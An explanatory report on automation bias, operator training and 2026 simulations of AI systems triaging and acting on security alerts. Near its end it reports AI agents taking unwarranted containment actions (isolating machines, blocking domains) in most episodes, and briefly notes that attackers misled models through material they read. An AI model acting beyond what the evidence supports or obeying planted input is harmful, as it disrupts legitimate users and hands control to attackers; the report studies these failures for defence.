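*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flying tasks. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

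Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. As reviewers, they therefore stopped only about 35% of the wrong instructions. At that rate, reviewing the generator alerts in the previous section would be worth 39 units instead of 72, which is still more than the 25 from acting at once.

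These students had perfect evidence in front of them, just as the chemical-plant students did. The difference may be that the aid was usually right and the joystick task needed constant attention, so checking rarely seemed worth the interruption. On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Doubting a system is evidently not enough to make people check it, although the students who thought the aid was wrong most often tended to make fewer errors.

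Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. On average, each correct announcement increased the number of correct responses by about 0.13, and each failure of the aid reduced the number by about 0.5. If the aid had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%, and the students had behaved the same way, the benefit would have disappeared.

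Studies of people supervising automatic control point in a similar direction, though less consistently. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews an experiment in which participants detected 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines themselves but fewer than 40% when they supervised an automated monitor. Pilots detected fewer than 60%. In related work, people noticed fewer of the automation's failures as it became more reliable, which suggests that people may miss the rare mistakes of a very good model. But Gawron also describes a landing simulation in which professional pilots missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand. Flying by hand can provide useful cues, but it also takes attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, likewise found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated task for attention.

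### How people come to accept wrong advice

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguishes three ways a person can follow bad advice: skipping part of the check, seeing the contradictory evidence but discounting it, or looking at that evidence without taking it in. In earlier experiments described in the paper, participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Between 21% and 75% of them accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most had skipped some of the necessary checks, especially if they had never seen the aid fail. An organisation could detect skipped checks by logging which evidence a reviewer opens, but the log would not show whether the reviewer took it in.

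Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three versions of an automated aid for diagnosing faults in an experiment with 56 engineering students. One version only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended a repair, and the third carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Students performed better with all three versions while the aid was working, but they also showed automation bias with all three. They had difficulty taking over by hand after the aid broke down only with the most automated version.

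Other experiments found that the kind of advice does affect the bias. In one that the same paper describes, pilots flew a simulator through icing conditions with an aid that either only identified where the ice was or also recommended what to do. When either aid was wrong, the pilots performed worse than they did with no aid, and their performance dropped further when the aid recommended an action. This fits a broader research finding that more automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle, particularly once the system chooses actions as well as diagnosing problems.

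In an experiment described in Gawron's review, thirty maritime students diagnosed faults on a ship using either a fully automatic system or one that made them enter the relevant readings. Both systems gave the same advice, but students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. This lends some support to asking people who review alerts what happened before showing them a button that approves the recommended response.

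### Whether a second person helps

Requiring two people to approve a risky action is a common safeguard. Skitka's second experiment tested a version of it with 144 students; 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments. The "pilot" also steered and pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" worked through multiplication problems.

The pairs did no better than the people working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.9 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. If each member of a pair had independently followed 54%, and either could have stopped the action, the pairs would have followed only about 29% of the wrong instructions. Their checks were therefore not independent. Skitka discusses several possible reasons, including distraction and social loafing,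 the tendency to make less effort when others share the job.

Telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no measurable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

The experiment tested two busy people sharing a display that showed them the machine's instruction. It doesn't rule out a benefit from a second reviewer who works separately and gives a judgement before seeing anyone else's. People can combine their judgements well in some settings. McCarley (2020) found that pairs used each other's judgements much more efficiently than individuals used the output of an automated aid.

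### Confidence scores and explanations

McCarley's participants judged whether a signal was present, with help from an aid that gave a verdict and an estimate of its own certainty. The aid was quite accurate, with a d′ of 3, but participants used it poorly. Their performance was close to that of the least efficient method McCarley modelled for combining the two judgements. Adding a confidence score to an alert evidently doesn't ensure that the reviewer will give it the right weight.

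Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar loss with plain red and green cues. Students would have reached a d′ of 3.03 by always following the more accurate cues, but when they combined those cues with their own view of the image, they reached only 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second. With the less accurate cues, they also did worse than the cues alone would have done.

This looks like the opposite of automation bias. Workload may explain the difference, since Skitka's students had several tasks and the image searchers had only one. Busy people may copy the system, while people with time to form their own opinion may give it too much weight. The chemical-plant experiments fit the claim about busy people, because students accepted more alarms unchecked when they had more to do. If this explanation is right, giving reviewers less to do would stop more wrong actions but might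 also lead them to dismiss more true alerts.

Confidence information may be more useful when the reviewer has no other source of information. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek cite evidence that alarms indicating the likelihood of an event improve operators' decisions in that situation.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a working control room. Most participants were students who had only minutes of practice and little to lose by a mistake. Real events were also far more common than in the first worked example, where they occur in one check in 10,000. They made up half the trials in the Illinois and image-search experiments, and about 5% in the chemical-plant group with the fewest faults. This difference matters because people can miss events simply because they are rare. The chemical-plant students also knew exactly how often their alarm was right, which few security analysts do.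 The studies of pilots suggest that expertise doesn't remove automation bias, but the percentages could be quite different among professionals.

These experiments also used simple alarms and scripted aids, whereas a current AI model can write a paragraph justifying its alert. They didn't test whether such an explanation helps a reviewer notice a mistake. The chemical-plant students benefited from a separate measurement that was always right. An explanation from the model that raised the alert may repeat the same error, so a reviewer probably also needs the original log or sensor trace.

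## Training operators for false alarms and rare real ones

Training has to prevent the two opposite habits seen in the laboratory: ignoring alerts because most are false, and approving them because the system is usually right. One analyst can have both habits, closing a noisy rule's alerts unread and approving a trusted model's containment requests just as quickly. Training against one habit can also strengthen the other. Trainees have a reason to dismiss alerts if the trainer stresses how rarely they are true, and to approve them if the trainer stresses the model's accuracy.

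Telling students to check made no measurable difference in Skitka's flight-simulation study. Other researchers have let trainees experience the system's mistakes, or have added artificial targets to make rare targets more frequent.

### Practising with a system that makes mistakes

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on the simulated life-support system described earlier. Its aid announced and diagnosed faults, and the students could check its work by opening gauges and graphs. The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students, but the other half got no alert for two of the ten. This second group had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each practice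 run how well they had done, so that they would learn of both faults the aid had missed.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and shown misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
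| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Students who had only been warned that the aid could fail caught up with those who had seen it miss faults in training, but only after it missed a fault in the test. In a real plant that first miss could be very expensive, so it is better for operators to experience one in training. But seeing misses did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The students who rejected it had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

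In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, a diagnostic aid gave students wrong diagnoses during practice. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which part of a system to distrust, so a course that demonstrates only false alarms may leave them unprepared for misses. The pattern also appeared in an experiment that tested people a week after training. Those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were still very likely to follow its wrong diagnoses, and the differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test.

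Seeing an aid make one mistake may be enough to change how people check its diagnoses. In the second life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving another wrong diagnosis. Only 2 of these 44 students followed that later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44, who had not seen the aid fail before. If the reviewer in the earlier generator example improved by the same amount, each review would be worth about 10 units more.

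In the longer sessions, which lasted about two hours, students who had seen the early mistake opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. They kept this up even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered, and they did not spend significantly more time checking. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, arguing that they would stop trusting it. A single mistake in training, which the instructor explains afterwards, seems much less likely to have that effect than frequent mistakes on the job.

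Some students opened the evidence but didn't take it in. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had looked at every reading they needed. Four of these five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. An instructor should therefore ask trainees what a reading showed as well as whether they opened it.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In the life-support experiments, some students made errors even after encountering the same kind of failure during practice, which is consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". But the experiments also suggest that the right experience can make such errors much less common, at least for a few hours.

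### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment to examine it, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 2025). *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same problem in people who had just completed their training.

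*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity mainly made people require more evidence before reporting a target. It had no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from harmless items. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, possibly because journals favoured striking results, so the true average effect could be smaller than the published one.

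When an analyst reviews only alerts, the prevalence of true cases among them equals the alerts' precision. In the first worked example this is 9%, well within the range Caruso and colleagues count as low. A filter that raised precision to nearly 50% might therefore reduce the workload and also help the analyst recognise the true alerts that remain. This is an inference from image searches, and reading security logs could be different.

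Very common targets cause the opposite error. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes research in which 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target. People raised more false alarms but did not report targets any faster. A reviewer whose system is nearly always right faces a similar mix of cases, so slowing that reviewer down may not be enough to stop wrong approvals.

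Researchers have tried many ways to reduce misses of rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. The evidence on whether a second searcher helps is mixed.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies that Wolfe's group tested increased detection. This remedy inserted short bursts of cases with many targets, and feedback on each answer, between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made people more willing to report a target. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin reports that the benefit for newly trained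 screeners continued into the next set of images, when banned objects were rare again. She suggests letting screeners search for a batch of simulated weapons before they start on real bags.

Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for the letter T among L-like shapes, and 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained a T. In one version, the researchers added 50 "probe" images that all contained a T, and told the students after each probe that a target had been present. Students found more of the ordinary targets with the probes, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. A burst of 50 extra images, half with targets, worked about as well.

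In a second experiment, 160 students looked for both a T and an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the probes. When every probe contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the probes, but they did not inspect more of each image. These results suggest that practice with fake ransomware alerts may do little to help a security team detect a slow data theft.

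It is less clear whether probes can increase detection without also increasing false alarms. Letters are easy to identify once someone looks at them, so false alarms were close to zero and unlikely to change much. People who expect more targets may well report more harmless cases when they review cluttered baggage images, or security logs that an innocent administrator could have produced.

### Threat image projection

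Many airports already insert artificial targets into real work through threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the procedure used with carry-on bags:

1. The airport keeps a library of recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other banned objects. The airport in the study had about 1,000 images in each of two libraries, showing each object from four angles.
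2. Software selects an image and merges it into the X-ray of a passenger's bag at a random position. This typically happens to between 1% and 4% of bags.
3. The screener inspects the bag as usual and presses a button on seeing anything suspicious.
4. The system immediately shows whether it had inserted a threat. If it had, the screener examines the X-ray again without the artificial object. If it had not, staff inspect the actual bag further.
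5. The system records whether the screener found each artificial threat. In the European Union, a screener whose detection rate is too low must take extra training.

The repeat inspection in step 4 matters because a bag with an artificial gun could also contain a real one. A security team that inserts test alerts would need a similar rule, so that an analyst who recognises a test still examines any real activity on the same computer.

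Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real banned objects through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on artificial threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real object. This makes the scores useful for assessing screeners, but it doesn't show that artificial threats made anyone better at finding real ones. Screeners found 79% of the objects in the covert tests and a higher share of the artificial threats.

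The average detection rate for artificial threats rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have become familiar with the images, since the airport guaranteed to replace only 10% of them each year. As scores approached the maximum, it also became harder to tell good screeners from excellent ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate nears 90%.

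Unrealistic test images can teach screeners to look for visual flaws instead of weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images and judged 34% of them unrealistic, either because of a visual flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or because no attacker would put the object there. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in trays and 8% for those projected onto bags. A security analyst could similarly learn to recognise a test alert from a strange account name or an overly tidy log.

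The effect on false alarms is also uncertain. The airport's system counted all rejected bags together, so Buser and colleagues could not separate mistaken reports of a threat from bags rejected for too much liquid or a laptop in the wrong place. A different kind of projection shows complete, prerecorded bags, some of them harmless, so it can measure false alarms as well as misses.

The laboratory results may not apply to airports, partly because the experiments used so many artificial targets. In Becker's first experiment, probes raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas at an airport they raise it from almost nothing to a few per cent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases detected no more cancers than having two people screen each image. Where a second reader is affordable, test cases may be more useful for measuring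 performance than for improving it.

Threat image projection can also be used where a machine raises the alarm first. Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a checked-baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically. Screeners using that scanner have to distinguish real threats from harmless bags that set off its alarm, which is close to the job of an analyst reviewing alerts from an AI model.

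### Written responses, drills and feedback

Control-room and security staff usually need training in how to respond to an alert as well as how to recognise a true one. Support for the practices below comes mainly from reasoning about operators' work, not from measured effects on real incidents.

A written response sheet for each alarm can state what the alarm means, which readings would confirm or contradict it, what to do in either case and how long the operator has. This gives operators something specific to do when they are tempted to ignore an alarm, and it directs them to evidence other than the system's recommendation. Bainbridge pointed out that such procedures cannot cover every possibility, and that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then depend on their intelligence when the instructions don't fit. The sheet should therefore include what to do when the readings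 match none of the listed causes.

Operators can practise that situation in simulator drills. According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of an industrial process, and still pictures can teach people to recognise some faults. Learning to recognise faults that appear as changes over time requires a moving simulation, and training fast, accurate reactions requires a highly realistic one. Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, but they can choose a fault that is unfamiliar to the trainee and assess how the trainee investigates it.

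A security team could use the November 2021 break-in at the Illinois supercomputing centre as a drill. An instructor could replay the alerts at their original speed and see whether trainees notice the downloaded files among all the login attempts. The instructor could then repeat the replay with one detail changed, making the download legitimate, to test whether trainees can reject a convincing false alert.

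Sending analysts a "correctly closed" message after each alert they dismiss might make them more reluctant to report a real one. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after every answer whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect larger. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that a harmless case was harmless, so people become still more reluctant to report a target. Summaries after a block of cases did not enlarge the effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

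Feedback that exaggerates misses can make people over-report. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which such feedback made participants too ready to report cancer. In a working team, false feedback would also damage trust once analysts found out. It is safer to have a second analyst examine a sample of closed alerts, then discuss any real attacks found and state accurately how many alerts were sampled.

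### Skills that operators rarely use

Bainbridge's central argument was that automation takes away the practice people need to take over from it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people remember knowledge better when they use it often. After years of watching an automatic process, an experienced operator may therefore perform like a beginner when it fails. The failure is also likely to require unusual actions, so the operator would need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on staff who had learned by running them manually, which later generations would not have done.

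Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no such preparation. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they mean. The students who opened the nitrogen reading but remembered it wrongly made a similar mistake almost thirty years later.

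The life-support experiments suggest that people lose the skills they stop using. In the experiment that compared three aids, only the students whose aid carried out the repairs had difficulty taking over by hand, while the others improved with practice. These students could still diagnose faults, probably because they still checked the aid's diagnoses. The experiment lasted hours, so it may greatly underestimate the loss after months or years.

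Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. A security team could similarly investigate some cases from the original logs with the model's verdict and explanation hidden. It could also practise a full shift without the model, including deciding which alerts to leave unread when there is not time for all of them. Running these exercises on a training copy of the system avoids weakening the live network's defence.

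Bainbridge argued that practice cannot prepare a person for every emergency. She wrote that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If that response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. She also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

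### A training programme based on this evidence

Before working on live alerts, trainees should experience at least one miss, one false alert and one wrong recommendation from the system they will use. The experiments support showing each kind of failure separately and making sure trainees learn that it happened. If the system uses a current AI model, the examples should include a fluent explanation that the original log contradicts, because scripted aids could not prepare people for that. The instructor should then ask what was in the log and which detail should have changed the decision.

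The team could insert test alerts into about 2% of the queue during normal work. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert handles 96 in an eight-hour shift, so about two would be tests. Buser and colleagues found that roughly 100 artificial threats gave a reasonable first indication of a screener's performance when the threats were difficult enough. If security tests are similarly consistent, the team would need about ten working weeks to assess an analyst. It should use about twice as many tests before penalising someone or requiring retraining.

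The tests should include every important type of attack, since practice with one may not help with another. They should also include harmless cases that look suspicious, especially where the model is usually right and the main danger is that operators will approve its mistakes. When an operator approves action on a test alert, the software must prevent that action from isolating a real computer. Occasional covert exercises can check whether operators who do well on test alerts also do well in a realistic attack.

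Regular manual investigation and drills without the model would complete the programme, although the case for them rests more on Bainbridge's argument than on measured results. The experiments do not establish how often to repeat any of this training. The life-support students' better checking lasted for a two-hour session, which is little evidence of what an operator will do after six quiet months. A team can schedule a refresher when operators miss more test attacks or wrongly approve more harmless cases, and then check whether it helped.

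## Simulations in which AI systems act on security alerts

A simulator records which alerts are true, so researchers can count the attacks an AI system stops and the harmless activity it interrupts. The most detailed such test is Jérémy Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the source of the engineer example and its two containment thresholds. Canale simulated a 200-person organisation modelled on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. The organisation's systems produce about 415,000 log events a day, which include 26 types of attack, as well as harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups.

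### Faster containment of fewer attacks

In the response experiment, 73 attacks began over a day and a half, and the detectors raised alerts on 39 of them. A Gemini language model read each alert and its underlying events, then gave a verdict and a confidence score. Canale compared human review of every alert with the automatic policy from the engineer example, which isolated suspects when the model's confidence was 0.8 or higher and closed alerts the model judged benign.

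| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic isolations a day | none | 16, of which 2 were wrong |

The automatic policy was three times as fast but stopped about half as many attacks, because no person saw an alert after the model closed it. Of about 76 alerts a day, the policy acted on 16 and sent 6 to a person. If each action dealt with one alert, the policy closed the other 54 or so. Only about 33 alerts a day were false, so at least 20 of those closures must have been mistakes.

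The comparison probably overstates how well human review performs, because the study describes the reviewer only by a delay and apparently assumes no errors. But the reviewer would have to dismiss nearly half of those 32 attacks to do as badly as the automatic policy.

The policy automated both isolating computers and closing alerts, but an organisation could automate only one. If the software isolated computers on confident "malicious" verdicts and left every other alert to a person, it would keep the quick response and miss no attacks through automatic closure. Canale didn't test this combination. People would still have to review about 60 alerts a day, so most of the labour that the automatic policy saved came from closing alerts.

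Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut isolations to 14 a day, of which 1.3 were wrong. Over the day and a half, 2 of 21 isolations were wrong, instead of 3 of 24. The stricter threshold avoided one wrong isolation but missed two correct ones, and these numbers are far too small to show whether it was better or worse.

Brier scores also suggest that the model's confidence was a poor guide. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The smaller of the two Gemini models in the study scored 0.25, and the larger scored 0.18.

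### How many attacks the model dismissed

Canale also measured the closures on their own, with no automatic isolation.

| | No model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts reaching staff each day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks lost | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alerts. They also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the detectors had found.

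The model misjudged real events, but none of its answers cited an event that was missing from the alert. A repeat run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, so asking it again would not have helped. Its judgement depended partly on knowing the organisation. When Canale removed information such as people's roles, usual hours and on-call duties, the share of all attacks that remained visible to staff fell from 30% to 21% with the smaller model.

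### Limiting what the model may close

Canale then built a complete system with fixed limits on the model. Rare and severe signals went straight to staff, as did any alert that the earlier software had given a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model could close other alerts only if its confidence was at least 0.9. Canale also changed the earlier software to spread suspicion along the links between people, devices and services, so one attack usually produced several alerts.

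Over three simulated periods of two days each, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached staff whatever Gemini 4 answered. The other 25 depended on its answer, and it dismissed none of them. It also cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The result was slightly worse on new data. Canale generated three more periods after fixing the design, and in those the model lost 4 of the 128 attacks the detectors had found, or about 3%. That is still roughly a tenth of the loss without the limits.

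The limits were part of the reason, but the change to the earlier software mattered more. Without the rules on confidence and risk, Gemini 4 would have lost 4 attacks in the original three periods instead of none. In the one period where Canale compared the two versions, staff saw 37% of the attacks with the old software and 67% with the new system, at the same rate of false alerts. Even under the limits, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. An organisation whose detectors usually raise one alert per attack can therefore expect less protection from the same rules.

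A rule for closing alerts cannot catch an attack that never raised one. The complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its detection rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

A rule based on confidence also fails if the confidence carries no information. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts whose example answers all gave a confidence of 0.9, and the model then reported 0.9 every time. The confidence rule therefore never stopped it, and it missed 15 of the 25 attacks it decided on. A version with twice as much training missed none but let through 10.2 false alerts a day.

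Canale next tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Closing a false alert earned 1 point, and sending it to a person earned nothing. Closing a true alert lost 1 point, and sending it to a person earned half a point. If $p$ is the probability that the alert is true, closing it earns $(1-p)-p = 1-2p$ on average, and sending it to a person earns $0.5p$. Closing therefore scores higher whenever $p$ is below 0.4, which is a very high threshold for ignoring a possible attack.

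Before this step, the model closed 36% of true alerts for types of attack missing from its training. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase, but the evidence is mixed. Raising the penalty for closing a true alert to 5 points lowers the break-even probability to about 15%, but it reduced wrong closures in only one of two runs. Whatever the cause, the reward includes a judgement about how bad a missed attack is compared with an unnecessary review, and the people who answer for missed attacks may never have seen that judgement.

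### A threshold that drifted

Canale tested drift on real files instead of simulated events, using a malware classifier trained on three months of Windows files, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files. Over the next eleven months, the false-positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

AUC, the usual measure of overall accuracy, hardly changed and never fell below 99.86%. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the worst month, the classifier still caught 98.6% of the malware.

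The rise is almost the same as the one that made automatic blocking the worst choice in the earlier invented example. A team that tracked only AUC and the detection rate would have missed it. Retraining the classifier every month cut the false positive rate in the worst month to 0.03%, but the rate in the other bad month stayed at 0.34%, so a team that retrains still needs to count its false positives.

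A change in software can do more damage than gradual drift. Another classifier, which reads a file's raw bytes, flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with programming tools represented in its training data and 29.9% of those built with other tools. If every flagged file were automatically quarantined, installing one unfamiliar but legitimate product could disable software across a company.

### Right and wrong containment in the same incident

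*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) lets language models isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset an account during a simulated attack. The attacker sends a deceptive email, uses stolen login details, moves to other computers and tries to steal data. The model has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, act, and submit a report. Scoring counts only the actions the model carries out, not those it only recommends in the report.

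Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. All of them identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of episodes. Every episode contained a real attack, so the models were mostly isolating or blocking too much rather than reacting when there was no attack. They took roughly three wrong actions for every seven right ones.

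In February 2026, *frontier security agents lack restraint* reported results for four more models. The last column of the table below is the wrong-action rate divided by the share of episodes in which the model acted.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, as a share of episodes with any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 93% |
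| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 look the most careful in the middle column mainly because they often did nothing. When they did act, they were wrong about as often as most of the other models. Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the data theft stage in all 15.

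Barnes attributes the errors to acting before checking. In the original test, the models looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. But waiting longer did not reliably help. Sonnet 4.6 first acted at about step 10 and checked its targets more often than any other model, yet it took a wrong action in nearly every episode. GPT-5.2 Codex first acted at about step 4 and did much better.

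Developers have since released stronger models, so these percentages describe early 2026. The test settings may also have held some models back. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without extra reasoning before answering, while Kimi K2.5 used it by default. With 40 episodes per model, differences of 10 or 15 percentage points could be due to chance. The increase from 45% for Sonnet 4.5 to 92.5% for Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be chance, and it is a good reason to repeat such a test before replacing a model with its next version.

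### Why other evaluations disagree

Results varied widely in other tests from 2026. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an AI investigation and found that, with each, the AI dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

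Tsegai and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4.1, but their task was also different. In the 98% test, the model received a selected recording of the relevant network traffic. GPT-4.1 received only an alert and a searchable archive of logs, so it had to decide what to look for and when to stop. Under one of the five methods, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. The model tended to treat an empty result as evidence that there was no attack, although it may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing.

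Asking the model to review its own answer reduced the number of correct decisions. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which closing an alert requires positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict using only the recorded evidence, and a third decides. The system dismissed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before sending one to an analyst.

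The stricter investigation seems to have helped more than the debate. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent alone caught the same number as all three agents together, and the other two mainly reduced false alarms. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) also found that the same model gave more accurate verdicts with a structured investigation than without one, although the study used small models and a single hypothetical alert.

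The 3.1% figure warrants caution because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about failed web requests, and neither rule produced a harmless alert in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives, slightly better than the AI system did. The comparison between methods is still informative because all of them were tested on the same alerts. In a second simulated scenario with more varied attacks, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

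Some models instead flag too much harmless activity. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models extracts from computer logs and asked whether they showed an attack. On one dataset, all five models recognised all five attacks, but they also flagged between 8% and 80% of the harmless extracts. Canale's models dismissed many attacks, and the difference may be partly due to the instructions, since Canale told the models that legitimate activity often looks suspicious. If such a sentence can shift a model's effective threshold, prompt changes need the same testing as threshold changes.

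Only one of these evaluations compares an AI system with people. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases based on real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. The researchers estimated that experienced analysts recognise about 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but they drew these estimates from working security centres and did not test analysts on the same cases. The agent may well miss fewer attacks than a hurried analyst, but it is no better at recognising false alarms.

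*SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten simulated break-ins. The models reliably found problems that had raised an alert, but struggled to find problems that had not and to finish the repair. An organisation that let such a model close the incident could leave the attacker with another way in.

Attackers can also mislead a model through material it has to read, and they sometimes succeeded in these tests. Error rates measured without such attempts are therefore likely to be too low.

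### Frequencies and costs outside the simulator

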